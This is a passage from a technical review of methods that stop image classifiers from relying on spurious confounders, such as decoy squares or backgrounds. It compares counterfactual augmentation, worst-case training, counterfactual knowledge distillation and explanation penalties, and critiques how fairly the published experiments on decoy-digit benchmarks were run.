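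If a grey rectangle appears only in images with a "not" label, the network can learn that the rectangle means "not" without changing how it uses backgrounds. A fill that blends in doesn't provide this cue. Consistent with this, Chang and colleagues found that counterfactual images worked best when the fill looked natural, as CAGAN's did on the nine-class set and on Waterbirds. But no fill was best on every dataset. Tiling did worse than no augmentation on the nine-class set, yet it was among the better fills for counterfactual images on photographs from wildlife cameras. CAGAN had not been trained on any images from those cameras, which may have hurt its results there. Chang and colleagues advise trying all of the fills.

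Augmentation can also deal with a misleading colour if the experimenters know about it, even though no mask can separate the colour from the object. When a class is associated with blue, Chang and colleagues suggest adding blue images without the class's shape as counterfactuals, and images of that shape in random colours as factual images.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method in which no one marks the images by hand. The method divides each image into regions and searches for those whose removal most favours a competing class over the right one. It replaces these regions with a mixture of blurred, low-detail and average-coloured versions of the image and keeps the label. This is meant to teach a network that recognises a swan only by its head to use the neck and wings as well. But without a mask, the method cannot distinguish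 the swan's head from a misleading background. It also discards any edit after which the network gives the wrong answer. If a network relied entirely on a decoy square, removing the square would change its answer, so the method would discard those edits. Chen and colleagues tested the method on variants of ImageNet, not on images with a known, masked confounder.

### From added noise to the worst case

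Apart from FGSM, all the fills so far replace or rearrange the old pixels. One can also leave the pixels in place and add something on top. Heo and colleagues build on this idea and treat the mask as a statement about which changes should not matter. With m equal to 1 at the irrelevant pixels, their loss for one image is

ℓ(f(x), y) + μ · max over ‖ξ‖∞ ≤ κ of ℓ(f(x + m·ξ), y)

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss ℓ. The second, weighted by μ, is the highest loss that any change ξ to the masked pixels can cause when no pixel changes by more than κ. The network therefore has to give the right answer for every version of the grey square within κ of the original. Unlike an explanation penalty, this loss depends only on the network's outputs, not on its input gradients. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a realistic network, so Heo and colleagues compare three approximations.

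**Avg-Ex** averages the loss over several random changes instead of taking the maximum. Each change adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the masked pixels.

Adding noise to the confounder removes much less information than replacing it at random. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 to each of the 16 pixels in the 7's square of shade 80, the square looks grainy, but its average shade is still 80, give or take 5. The neighbouring shades, 55 and 105, are 25 away, so a network that averages over the square would identify the right shade about 99% of the time. If the square got a random new shade instead, it would carry no information about the digit. Heo and colleagues prove for a linear regression that a model trained on such noise keeps using the confounder, and relies on it more as it covers more pixels.

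**PGD-Ex** searches for the worst-case change. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, a standard way to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. Like the Adv-R4 penalty, PGD-Ex changes the masked pixels step by step, but it chooses each step to increase the prediction loss and keeps every pixel within κ of its original value. The network then trains on the resulting image. Chang and colleagues' FGSM fill is a single-step version. They also tried PGD, which gave similar results but took more computation.

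**IBP-Ex** instead uses an upper bound on the true maximum. It applies interval bound propagation (IBP), the interval arithmetic used in the Cert-R4 penalty, to the network's output rather than its gradients. When each masked pixel can take any value from x − κ to x + κ, IBP gives a lower and an upper bound on each class's logit. The loss combines the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all the others. If the network still classifies the image correctly with these logits, no permitted change to the square can make it wrong.

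The earlier example of a network that tells sevens from threes by one masked pixel shows how PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex behave. Its output z (positive for "3") rises from −5 to +5 between brightnesses of 120 and 140 and is flat elsewhere, including at the training values of 80 for a 7 and 180 for a 3. With κ = 60, the pixel in the 7 can take any value from 20 to 140. The worst value is 140, where the network classifies the image as a 3 with high confidence, so the loss on this image rises from 0.007 to 5.0. The worst-case loss therefore penalizes the shortcut, which the gradient penalty did not. But with κ = 30, the pixel can only reach 110, where the output is still flat, so the loss does not rise and the shortcut is not penalized.

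So κ has to match the range over which the confounder varies. In the ten-digit version, the shades run from 30 to 255, and the permitted ranges around these extremes meet only if κ is at least 112.5. Below that, a network could correctly classify every permitted version of both a 0 and a 9 using only the square.

Even when κ is large enough, PGD can get stuck on the flat stretch around 80, as Adv-R4 can. With κ = 60, a random starting point would land on the ramp about one time in six. PGD can therefore underestimate the worst case, and Heo and colleagues point out that it has no guarantee on the quality of the solution it finds.

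Interval bounds err in the opposite direction. The example network computes

z = −5 + ½·ReLU(s − 120) − ½·ReLU(s − 140)

With κ = 100, the brightness s can reach 180, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 60 and the second between 0 and 40. Interval arithmetic treats the two as independent and puts z between −25 and +25, although the true range is −5 to +5. Such overestimates grow with every layer. Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex, which is fast, only for networks with fewer than four layers. PGD-Ex has no such limit, but it takes more computation because each search step needs another pass through the network.

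Heo and colleagues also have a theorem in favour of worst-case training, to go with their theorem against gradient penalties. It concerns the same regression with one relevant input and one shortcut. Let C be the largest distance, measured along the shortcut's axis, between any possible input and the nearest input on which training achieved a low loss. Moving the shortcut then changes the output by at most

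2C · (α/β) · δ_max · f_max

As before, a small α/β means a smooth function. Here δ_max is the largest distance of any input from the training data along the shortcut's axis, and f_max is the largest output. If training covers the whole range of the shortcut, C is zero and the output cannot change, even if the function is not smooth. But the theorem takes C as given. When the mask covers half an image, the search can reach only a small part of the possible changes, so C may be far from zero.

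### Letting the model choose the edit

The search in PGD-Ex needs a mask, and because it changes pixels one by one, it produces noise-like patterns rather than, for example, a different kind of background. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) avoids both limitations by searching among realistic images and obtaining a judgement afterwards. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) extended it.

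CFKD starts with a trained classifier and repeats four steps.

1. For each training image, it chooses a different label as the target. For a 7, this might be 3.
2. A generative model edits the image until the classifier gives the target label.
3. A teacher, who may be a person or a program, says whether the true class has changed as well.
4. If it has not, the edited image joins the training set with its original label. The classifier then trains again on the larger set.

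If the classifier relies on the square, an easy way to change its answer from 7 to 3 is to repaint the square in the shade of a 3. The strokes still form a 7, so the teacher rejects the change, and the image returns labelled 7 with the wrong square. Random replacement produces the same kind of image by chance. Once the classifier stops using the square, the generator has to alter the strokes to change the answer, and the teacher labels the result a 3.

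The versions differ in how they handle an image whose true class has changed. In 2023, Bender and colleagues added it to the training set with its new label. The text of the 2025 paper still describes this, but its printed algorithm adds only images whose class has stayed the same, and its descriptions of the teachers match the algorithm.

The generative model is necessary because changing a classifier's answer by adjusting pixels directly usually produces an adversarial example, which looks unchanged to a person and leaves the teacher with nothing to judge. In 2023, Bender and colleagues searched among the internal codes of an image generator, so that every step produced a plausible image. They continued until the classifier was 80% confident in the target label, because images right on the boundary between two classes hardly move that boundary when added to the training set. Going much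 further would have produced images no longer connected to the originals.

The 2025 version uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The generator must also be able to change the confounder alone. If it turns a 7 with a 7's square into a 3 with a 3's square, the teacher accepts the change, and the training set gains no image that contradicts the shortcut. When Bender and colleagues replaced their editing method with older ones in 2025, the improvement disappeared on some datasets.

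CFKD can deal with confounders that cannot be masked. In 2023, Bender and colleagues worked with microscope images of rat ovaries, in which a classifier had to distinguish two stages of follicle, the structure that contains an egg cell. Biologists tell the stages apart by the number of cell layers around the egg. Heatmaps showed that the classifier was not using this rule, but not what it was using instead. The edited images showed that it was using size, because the generator changed the classifier's answer by making the follicle larger or smaller. Size has no location in the image, so there are no pixels to mask, but an expert who compares the original and edited images can see that the number of layers is the same.

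Human teachers see each pair of images on a simple web page and accept or reject the change. The 2023 paper also offers a faster option: software groups similar edits on a two-dimensional map, and the expert draws boxes around the groups that show an invalid strategy. A mask can also serve as the teacher. In the 2025 version, the mask M is +1 at the relevant pixels and −1 elsewhere, and the program multiplies the size of the change at each pixel by M and adds up the results. A negative total means that most of the change fell outside the object, so the image should keep its original label. As a control, Bender and colleagues tried a teacher that answered at random, and the classifier fell to chance level, so the extra images alone were not the source of the improvement.

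CFKD also uses the teacher's answers to help decide when to stop, because validation accuracy is unreliable when the validation images are confounded too. It generates edits of the validation images and measures the share that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. Bender and colleagues call this share the feedback accuracy, and they keep the version of the classifier with the highest value.

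CFKD needs a good generative model for the type of image in question and a teacher for every round, but it does not need masks or advance knowledge of the confounder. Of the five correction methods that Delzer and Bender compared in 2026, it was the only one that worked without labels for which images contain the confounder. However, most experiments in the 2025 paper used an "oracle" as the teacher, a second network trained on data without the confounder. Bender and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 that this is unrealistic, because anyone with such data should simply train on it. Results with an oracle show what CFKD can do with a nearly perfect teacher, so they are not directly comparable with results from methods that had only masks.

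## Setting up a fair trial

Choices that are less visible than using an oracle teacher can also decide the outcome of a comparison before training starts: which images the experimenters use to pick settings, how many settings they try, and how closely the test resembles one method's training.

### Validation images

Every method has settings that training does not learn, such as λ, weight decay, or the maximum pixel change κ in worst-case training. Experimenters usually train a network for each combination of settings, measure its accuracy on separate validation images, and test only the most accurate one. If the validation images contain the confounder as often as the training images do, this procedure is biased against any correction, because networks that use the grey square do well on those images. A λ of zero may then look best.

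The error can be very large. Delzer and Bender trained networks to tell dark foreground squares from bright ones, with background brightness as the confounder. An uncorrected network classified 97.5% of validation images correctly but only 51.1% of images in a balanced test set.

On Waterbirds, Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the dataset's balanced validation set. About 600 of its 1,199 images show a bird on the unusual background, compared to about 240 in the training set. A practitioner with such a validation set would have more than twice as many of these exceptions for choosing settings as for training, and would know the background of each. It might be better to train on them. Deep Feature Reweighting, one of the methods that Delzer and Bender compared, does this without masks by retraining the network's last layer on a balanced set. For photographs from wildlife cameras,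 Chang and colleagues took the validation images from locations in the training set, then tested on both those locations and new ones. This requires nothing unusual of the practitioner, but the validation images do not show how well a setting will work at a new location.

Heo and colleagues gave each validation digit the decoy of another digit, as in their test set. This takes no extra images, but it assumes that the practitioner can replace the confounder convincingly and knows how it will change after deployment. Such a practitioner could also change the training digits this way, a very direct form of augmentation that Heo and colleagues did not include in their comparison. They split the skin-lesion images at random, so the validation set has the same link between patches and benign lesions as the training set. It still contains hundreds of benign lesions without a patch, enough to measure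 accuracy on that group.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task harder. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only two validation images from each minority group (images whose confounder value rarely occurs with their label). They chose settings by the average accuracy over four groups, so a single minority image could change the score by 12.5 percentage points. If 20 candidate networks each classify only 30% of a minority group correctly, each has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one network would do so is about 85%. The errors are not independent, since all the networks are tested on the same two images, but a poor network can still be selected by luck.

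This happened in Delzer and Bender's experiments. P-ClArC removes the confounder's direction from the activations of a chosen layer. When they used it on a hair-colour classifier confounded by gender, validation accuracy was highest at layer 1 and test accuracy at layer 6. On the follicle images, the chosen version scored 76.6% on the test set, while a version that differed only in how they computed the direction would have scored 81.1%. Even this design assumes that someone has labelled the confounder in every validation image. When they inferred those labels by clustering heatmaps of the follicles, choosing a version of RR-ClArC by validation score was hardly better than choosing at random.

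### Tuning effort

The two main comparisons searched different ranges.

| Comparison | Method | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues | Input-gradient penalty | λ: 1, 10, 100, 1,000; weight decay: 0.0001, 0.01, 1, 10 |
| | CDEP | λ: 1, 10, 100, 1,000 |
| | Avg-Ex | σ: 0.03, 0.3, 1, 1.5, 2 |
| | PGD-Ex | κ: from 0.03 to 5 |
| | IBP-Ex | κ: from 0.01 to 2 |
| Chang and colleagues | Input-gradient penalty (Sal) | λ: powers of ten from 0.0001 to 1,000 |
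| | FGSM fill | Step size: seven values from 0.15 to 0.9 |

Heo and colleagues first chose the learning rate, weight decay and starting weights that worked best for the ERM baseline, then kept them for the other methods. They searched over weight decay again only for the gradient penalty. If they tried every combination, they tested 16 settings for the gradient penalty and four for CDEP.

For their main results, Chang and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 on ImageNet-9 (their set of nine broad classes), 10 on Waterbirds and 100 on the camera photographs. Because these values differ so widely, a search over a short list could easily miss the right range. Practitioners also can't copy λ from one paper to another, because Chang and colleagues average the squared gradients over the masked pixels, whereas Heo and colleagues add them up.

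Heo and colleagues also measured how accuracy on their decoy digits changed with λ and κ.

| Method | Setting | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-Ex | κ = 0.1 | 19.1 | 13.6 |
| | κ = 1 | 62.5 | 40.1 |
| | κ = 2 | 74.6 | 52.8 |
| | κ = 3 | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| | κ = 4 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| | κ = 5 | 57.0 | 42.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty | λ = 5 | 39.2 | 21.5 |
| | λ = 20 | 49.1 | 33.2 |
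| | λ = 100 | 50.1 | 35.2 |
| | λ = 1,000 | 49.6 | 30.5 |

Their main results give the gradient penalty an average accuracy of 72.5% and PGD-Ex, with κ = 3, 67.6%. With κ = 2, PGD-Ex would have come out ahead on average accuracy. (It leads on worst-group accuracy either way.)

No value of λ in the table gives a result within 20 points of 72.5%. Heo and colleagues also list results for λ = 10, but these match their Group DRO results exactly, including the standard deviations, so they are probably a copying error. (Group DRO is a method that concentrates training on the worst group.) A λ of 1 does not seem to explain the gap either, since it gave 59.5% with a negligible κ of 0.0001. The remaining possible explanation is weight decay, which the sensitivity test does not list. This would fit the evidence from the original Decoy MNIST that the penalty depends heavily on weight decay, but Heo and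 colleagues did not publish the figures needed to confirm or rule it out.

They describe their results as broadly stable, which is true of PGD-Ex combined with the gradient penalty but not of either method alone. The combination stayed above 91% for any λ from 0.1 to 5 with κ = 3, and for any κ from 1 to 5 with λ = 1. The number of search steps can also matter. On skin lesions, PGD-Ex was stable across values of κ with seven steps, but its worst-group accuracy became unstable with 25.

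Too strong a penalty can lower accuracy. On Waterbirds images of birds with the unusual background, Chang and colleagues got 76.1% with ordinary training, 77.6% with λ = 10 and 72.4% with λ = 1,000. Augmentation has an equivalent setting, which is how to fill in the area where the bird was removed. Accuracy on the same images ranged from 71.7% to 85.6% across five fill methods, so researchers who try all five and report the best one have tuned augmentation too.

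More tuning does not always help a method. Delzer and Bender tuned RR-ClArC with λ values from 0.1 to 10 million, but ran CFKD close to its default settings because a full search would have taken too long. With so few minority images for validation, each additional setting was another chance to select a network that scored well by luck. They suspect that Group DRO gave more consistent results partly because it had few settings to tune. CFKD had the separate advantage of an oracle teacher.

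### Augmentation that resembles the test

Chang and colleagues left out background swapping on ImageNet-9 because the swapped images overlapped with the test images. The same overlap arises with randomised patches on decoy digits. Friedrich and colleagues made counterexamples by randomising the pixels of the square, then tested all methods on digits whose squares had random shades.

Suppose each training copy has a square of one random shade. A copy of a 7 might then have a square of shade 180, just like a 7 in the test set. The augmented network has in effect trained on extra samples from the test distribution, while the penalised network has trained only on 7s with a shade of 80. If the two score equally well, the penalised network has generalised further. Using speckled squares in the copies reduces the overlap, because the test squares are plain.

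Whether this is unfair depends on what the test is for. A practitioner who only needs the network to ignore the shade should give augmentation full credit, because it is meant to cover every shade. But the score is weak evidence about other changes, such as a larger square or one in the middle of an edge. A second test with a change that no method has trained on would help. The simplest is to use plain MNIST digits without the square. The usual skin-lesion test is closer to this, because a lesion without a patch differs from one with a patch of random pixels.

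Noise tests can have the same problem. Heo and colleagues also used Salient-ImageNet, a set of photographs with masks for relevant and irrelevant regions. One of their measures compares accuracy after adding noise to the irrelevant region with accuracy after adding noise to the relevant one. PGD-Ex trains on images with altered irrelevant pixels, which are very similar to the test images with noise in the irrelevant region. The gradient penalty does not use such images in training.

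### Running time and architecture

Heo and colleagues timed five methods on the skin-lesion images, all using the same type of graphics card. The table adds two methods that they did not time.

| Method | Running time (ERM = 1) | Suitable networks |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | 2.3 | Any differentiable network |
| IBP-Ex | 2.2 | Small networks |
| PGD-Ex | 4.9 | Any differentiable network |
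| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 3.5 | Small networks |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 7.0 | Any differentiable network |
| Activation-map penalty | Not timed | Convolutional networks |
| Randomised copies | Not timed | Any classifier |

(Their text mentions a tenfold difference between PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex, but their own measurements show a factor of 2.2.)

These times are for one training run, and searching for settings requires many runs. Trying sixteen combinations of λ and weight decay, at 2.3 times an ordinary run each, takes as long as about 37 ordinary runs. Heo and colleagues tried five values of κ for PGD-Ex on the skin lesions, which at 4.9 times each takes as long as about 25. The penalty takes less time per run but can take more time to tune, so a fair comparison should give each method the same total computing time.

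Simple fills are easy to make, but they enlarge the training set. Adding one image with a changed background and one with the object removed for each original roughly triples the work of a pass through the data. CFKD was the most computationally demanding method in Delzer and Bender's study, even with only one round. RR-ClArC made each pass 10% to 100% slower than ordinary training, depending on the layer, and sometimes needed more than 200 passes. Among the penalties, Friedrich and colleagues found the one based on influence functions (RBR) especially slow, and they had to cap its loss to keep training from diverging.

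All methods should use the same network, so one method's architecture limits affect the whole comparison. To include IBP-Ex, Heo and colleagues used small networks without pretraining for the digits, leaves and skin lesions. Rieger and colleagues had used a large pretrained network for the skin lesions, which may be one reason CDEP ranks differently in the two papers. On Salient-ImageNet, Heo and colleagues switched to ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, and reported no results for IBP-Ex or CDEP.

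### How many runs

Training the same network twice gives different results because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Experimenters therefore repeat each run with several random seeds. Heo and colleagues and Chang and colleagues used three seeds, and Friedrich and colleagues used five. Delzer and Bender corrected one starting network per dataset and reported no error bars.

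Three runs per method are too few for a reliable comparison when results vary widely. Heo and colleagues took benign skin images with patches and painted over the patches in the average colour. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD-Ex and from 98.5% to 81.6% for IBP-Ex, and they concluded that IBP-Ex is more robust to such changes. But the standard deviations after the change were 17.0 and 16.5 points, so the 19.4-point difference between the methods has a standard error of about 13.7. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +57, so PGD-Ex could easily be the better method. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take about a dozen runs of each method.

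A higher average can also come with a greater risk of a poor run. On Waterbirds with the unusual background, filling in the removed bird with grey gave 81.9% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, while randomising the background gave 80.7% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Someone who can do only one training run might reasonably prefer to randomise the background.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how runs are averaged, because the worst group can change from run to run. For Avg-Ex on skin lesions, the three groups had average accuracies of 62.3%, 97.8% and 71.0% across runs, but Heo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 55.2% because they took the lowest group accuracy in each run and then averaged those values. Averaging each group first would have given 62.3%, so two papers with identical results can report figures about seven points apart.

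Training with more seeds does not remove the error from a small test set. Heo and colleagues set aside 15% of the skin images for testing, so their test set has about 340 malignant images. At 65% accuracy on those images, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

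## Results on decoy digits

The original decoy-digit task was so easy that mediocre corrections scored almost as well as good ones. When later experimenters replaced the digits with images of clothes or enlarged the decoy, the largest gap between methods grew from two or three points to more than fifty.

### The original square

In 2017, Ross and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, which reached only 55% accuracy on the test images with ordinary training. They then added the input-gradient penalty (RRR), for which their usual λ was 1,000, and reported that it overcame the decoy's effect.

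In 2019, Rieger and colleagues compared three penalties on this task, using a network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They chose λ on validation images, from a range of 0.1 to 10,000, and averaged the results over thirty runs. Accuracy was 60.1% with ordinary training, 99.0% with RRR, and 97.2% with CDEP, their own relevance-based penalty. The third penalty used expected gradients, which average gradients at points between an image and other training images, and reached 97.8%.

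RRR made about a third as many errors as CDEP (1.0% against 2.8%), although Rieger and colleagues describe the three penalties as roughly equal. If their reported margins (±1.0 and ±0.8) are standard deviations across the thirty runs, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

They also compared the penalties on ColorMNIST, their variant in which each digit has its own colour. The test images have the colours inverted, so a network that relies on colour alone gets almost everything wrong. Ordinary training and RRR both scored 0.2%. Expected gradients reached 10.0%, but only because a strong penalty made the network give the same answer for every image. CDEP, applied to single pixels, made the only real improvement, reaching 31.0%. As Rieger and colleagues point out, converting the images to greyscale would solve the problem, so changing the data would be far more effective here than any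 of the penalties.

### Clothes in place of digits

Fashion-MNIST's clothing images have the same format as the digits, so experimenters can put the same squares in their corners. Schramowski and colleagues did this in 2020 and reached 82% by adding one counterexample (an edited copy) for each training image.

In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues tested six corrections on the digits and the clothes. They too used a small convolutional network, with 20 filters in the first layer and 50 in the second. They trained it for 50 passes through the data and averaged the results of five runs. For augmentation, they added one copy of each training image with the pixels of the square randomised. The squares lowered accuracy on the clothes, and the last column of the table shows how much of that loss each method recovered.

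| Method | Decoy MNIST (%) | Decoy Fashion-MNIST (%) | Loss recovered on clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no squares in the data | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 89.1 ± 0.5 | – |
| Ordinary training | 78.9 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 2.5 | 0% |
| RRR (input gradients) | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 89.4 ± 0.4 | 101% |
| Randomised copies (CE) | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 87.7 ± 0.8 | 95% |
| RBR (influence functions) | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 87.6 ± 0.8 | 95% |
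| RRR-G (activation maps) | 97.4 ± 0.7 | 78.6 ± 4.0 | 66% |
| CDEP (relevance scores) | 97.1 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 3.5 | 60% |
| HINT (reward for the right region) | 96.6 ± 0.4 | 58.2 ± 2.3 | 0% |

On the digits, all six methods score within 2.5 points of each other and close to the 98.8% that the network achieves without any squares. Digits are easy to recognise, so a network that stops using the square can classify nearly all of them by their strokes. The square is also easy to ignore, because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image with a margin of about four pixels, and the squares fit into that margin. The network can ignore all four corners of every image without losing any strokes. Even an imprecise penalty can achieve this, because suppressing a few extra pixels around the square barely affects accuracy.

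Ignoring the corners works less well for clothes than for digits, because sleeves, hems and shoes often extend to the edge of the picture and the network loses useful evidence. Clothes are also harder to classify, which makes the square more useful as a cue. The uncorrected network loses 31 points because of the square, compared with 20 on the digits.

The training accuracies fit this explanation. Without squares, the network classified 98.7% of the clothes in the training set correctly, and RRR matched that figure. RRR-G reached only 90.2% and CDEP 89.8%, so these two penalties seem to have made the clothes harder to learn, in RRR-G's case probably because of its coarse grid.

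HINT recovered none of the lost accuracy on the clothing images. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding attention to the right region is not enough to make a network stop relying on the decoy square. Poor tuning may be a better explanation, since HINT gained 21 points on the same images when its masks were incomplete.

Each λ in this comparison was the one that gave the highest accuracy on the unconfounded test images. This favoured the penalties, because the randomised copies have no λ to tune. Variation between runs doesn't explain RRR's 1.7-point lead over the copies on the clothes, but the lead could shrink if both methods were tuned equally. Friedrich and colleagues tried only one copy per image, and more copies would have further weakened the link between the square and the label.

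Training with copies was also much faster than training with an explanation penalty. On the digits, ordinary training took 96 seconds, training with copies 178, RRR-G 291, CDEP 451, RRR 492 and RBR 1,009. For a small decoy like this, the copies gave nearly the same accuracy as RRR in just over a third of the time, not counting the runs RRR needed to find λ.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the methods can repair a network that already relies on the square. They trained it normally for 50 passes, then switched on the correction. RRR, RRR-G, HINT and the copies restored the test accuracy, although with RRR it first dropped sharply. CDEP and RBR failed. They suspect that RBR's loss was hard to balance against the prediction loss here.

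Uncorrected accuracy on the original square is 55% for Ross and colleagues, 60.1% for Rieger and colleagues, and 78.9% for Friedrich and colleagues, even though the last two used similar networks. A gain of 20 points in one paper can therefore lead to about the same final accuracy as a gain of 39 in another, so it is safer to compare a method's accuracy with that of the same network without squares.

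### A decoy that fills half the picture

Heo and colleagues redesigned the task in 2023 because all the methods had done about equally well on the original. Half of each image shows the digit, and the other half is a decoy, a simple colour feature that reveals the label in the training images but belongs to some other digit in the validation and test images. The two halves swap sides at random. The mask covers the decoy half, about 392 of the 784 pixels, instead of 16 in the original task. The classifier had three hidden layers of 512 units and no convolutional layers.

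Swapping the sides removes the easy solution of ignoring a fixed part of the image, because every pixel belongs to the decoy in some images and to the digit in others. The network has to identify which half contains the digit and ignore the other half.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 15.1 ± 1.3 | 10.5 ± 5.4 |
| RRR | 72.5 ± 1.7 | 46.2 ± 1.1 |
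| Integrated-gradient penalty | 26.7 ± 1.3 | 17.6 ± 1.2 |
| CDEP | 14.5 ± 1.8 | 10.0 ± 0.7 |
| Added noise (Avg-Ex) | 29.5 ± 0.3 | 19.5 ± 1.4 |
| Worst-case search (PGD-Ex) | 67.6 ± 1.6 | 51.4 ± 0.3 |
| Worst-case bounds (IBP-Ex) | 68.1 ± 2.2 | 47.6 ± 2.0 |

The groups here are the ten digits. In a side experiment, Heo and colleagues tried integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a reference image, such as a blank one, to the real image.

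RRR has the highest average accuracy and PGD-Ex the highest worst-group accuracy. Each leads the other by about five points on its measure, and both gaps are much larger than the variation between the three runs. The difference between RRR and IBP-Ex is too small to interpret on either measure. Even RRR misclassifies more than a quarter of the digits on average, and every method misclassifies about half or more of the images of its hardest digit.

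Noise did poorly, as one would expect, because a network can average it away. The type of augmentation matters a great deal. PGD-Ex and Avg-Ex use the same masks and change only the masked pixels, but their average accuracies differ by 38 points.

The 72.5% figure for RRR may be too high. Heo and colleagues list the same results, 64.1% average and 28.1% worst-group accuracy, for Group DRO and for RRR with λ = 10, and these numbers may belong to RRR. Group DRO only changes how much weight each group gets in training, and the decoy reveals the label in every group of this dataset, so Group DRO seems unlikely to raise accuracy from 15% to 64%. If the lower figures are the correct ones for RRR, PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex both beat it on both measures, and by about 20 points on the hardest digit.

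The gradients that Heo and colleagues measured suggest that RRR and worst-case training (IBP-Ex) fail in different ways. The RRR network responds weakly to everything, including the digit, with an implied gradient on the digit half of roughly 0.009. The IBP-Ex network responds strongly to the digit, with an implied gradient of roughly 130, but still responds noticeably to the decoy. Combining the two methods raised the average accuracy to about 97%, which supports this interpretation.

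The gradients don't predict accuracy well, though. IBP-Ex's ratio of decoy to digit gradients is five times better than RRR's, but its average accuracy is no higher. The gradients measure the effect of small changes around the training images, whereas the test replaces the whole decoy with that of another digit.

Heo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how much weight, or attention, to give each patch when processing the others. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 10.0%. Penalizing attention to the masked patches raised this to 19.0%, but worst-group accuracy was 8.1%. PGD-Ex reached 64.6% on average, close to its earlier result on a very different architecture, and 37.4% on the worst group. They did not report RRR for the transformer, so the experiment does not show whether the input-gradient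 penalty carries over as well.

### Back to the small square in 2025

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, the 2025 paper that proposed the R4 penalties, went back to using the original small square. Its network was simpler than the others, with a single hidden layer of 512 units.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 63.9 ± 1.2 | 22.4 ± 1.7 |
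| RRR | 92.2 ± 0.7 | 85.4 ± 5.9 |
| RRR with smoothed gradients | 93.3 ± 0.2 | 85.3 ± 1.9 |
| IBP-Ex | 89.7 ± 0.5 | 83.7 ± 4.2 |
| Rand-R4 | 93.3 ± 0.2 | 88.9 ± 1.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 93.5 ± 0.2 | 89.5 ± 1.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 97.0 ± 0.1 | 94.7 ± 0.4 |

RRR's average accuracy is 2.5 points higher than IBP-Ex's, but their worst-group results vary too much between runs to tell which is better. Averaging RRR's gradients over noisy copies of the image adds about a point. This simple change matches Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 on average accuracy, although those two do better on the hardest digit.

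Cert-R4 makes fewer than half as many errors as the next best method in the table, but this result depends on the number of layers in the network. When the experimenters changed that number, Cert-R4's accuracy fell rapidly, probably because interval bounds become very loose in deeper networks. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 were less affected by extra layers. In some cases, such as a network with three layers, their worst-group accuracy was as much as 40% higher than that of RRR and IBP-Ex.

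The table also overstates what RRR's penalty contributes. RRR was trained with weight decay but the ERM baseline was not, and RRR's accuracy depended on weight decay rather than on the share of training images with masks. The shares tested apparently included zero, and without masks RRR is ordinary training with weight decay. If so, weight decay accounts for most or all of the rise from 63.9% to 92.2%, and a properly tuned ERM baseline would have scored about as well as RRR.

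This does not seem to apply to every network. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments on the same kind of digits, RRR gained 20 points with correct masks but only one with empty masks, so nearly all of the gain depended on the mask. Cert-R4 also avoids the problem. It was trained without weight decay, and adding some barely changed its accuracy.

### Which rankings hold across versions

RRR beats CDEP in every trial where the decoy has its own region of the image. The gap is about two points on the original square in both papers that compare them, 13 points on the clothing images, and 58 points on the half-picture decoy. With the lower figure of 64.1% for RRR, the last gap would be 50 points. CDEP wins only on ColorMNIST, where the confounder and the digit occupy the same pixels.

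There is no such ranking between RRR and augmentation. On digits with a small square, RRR and randomised copies are tied. On clothes, RRR is slightly ahead, but it was better tuned. In the 2025 trial, RRR beats IBP-Ex on the small square, at least on average accuracy. On the half-picture decoy, the order of RRR and PGD-Ex depends on the measure used, average or worst-group accuracy, and on which of Heo and colleagues' figures for RRR is correct.

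Results depend more on the specific method than on whether it is an explanation penalty or a form of counterfactual augmentation. On the half-picture decoy, penalties range from 14.5% to 72.5% and augmentation from 29.5% to 68.1%. A paper that tests one weak penalty against one strong form of augmentation, or the reverse, can easily find a large gap that is little evidence of how the two families compare overall.

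None of these trials replaced the decoy half with a random colour, which would be a useful comparison. The trials with randomised copies all used small squares, and Heo and colleagues tested noise and worst-case changes instead. Random replacement would remove the link that noise leaves intact, and it is much simpler than a worst-case search. It would also come very close to training on the test distribution.

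### Why the papers disagree about CDEP

On the original square, Rieger and colleagues reported 97.2% accuracy for CDEP, and Friedrich and colleagues reported 97.1%. Heo and colleagues, however, reported 14.5%, which is no better than ordinary training on the same images.

Heo and colleagues attribute the difference to the decoy in their dataset, which takes up much more of the image. Its size is surely part of the explanation, but RRR gained more than 50 points on the same dataset. The penalty on integrated gradients also did badly, at 26.7%. Like CDEP, it scores how much a pixel contributes to the answer, whereas RRR uses only the gradient. Penalties on contributions may therefore be less suited to large decoys in general, although two methods in a single trial are not much evidence.

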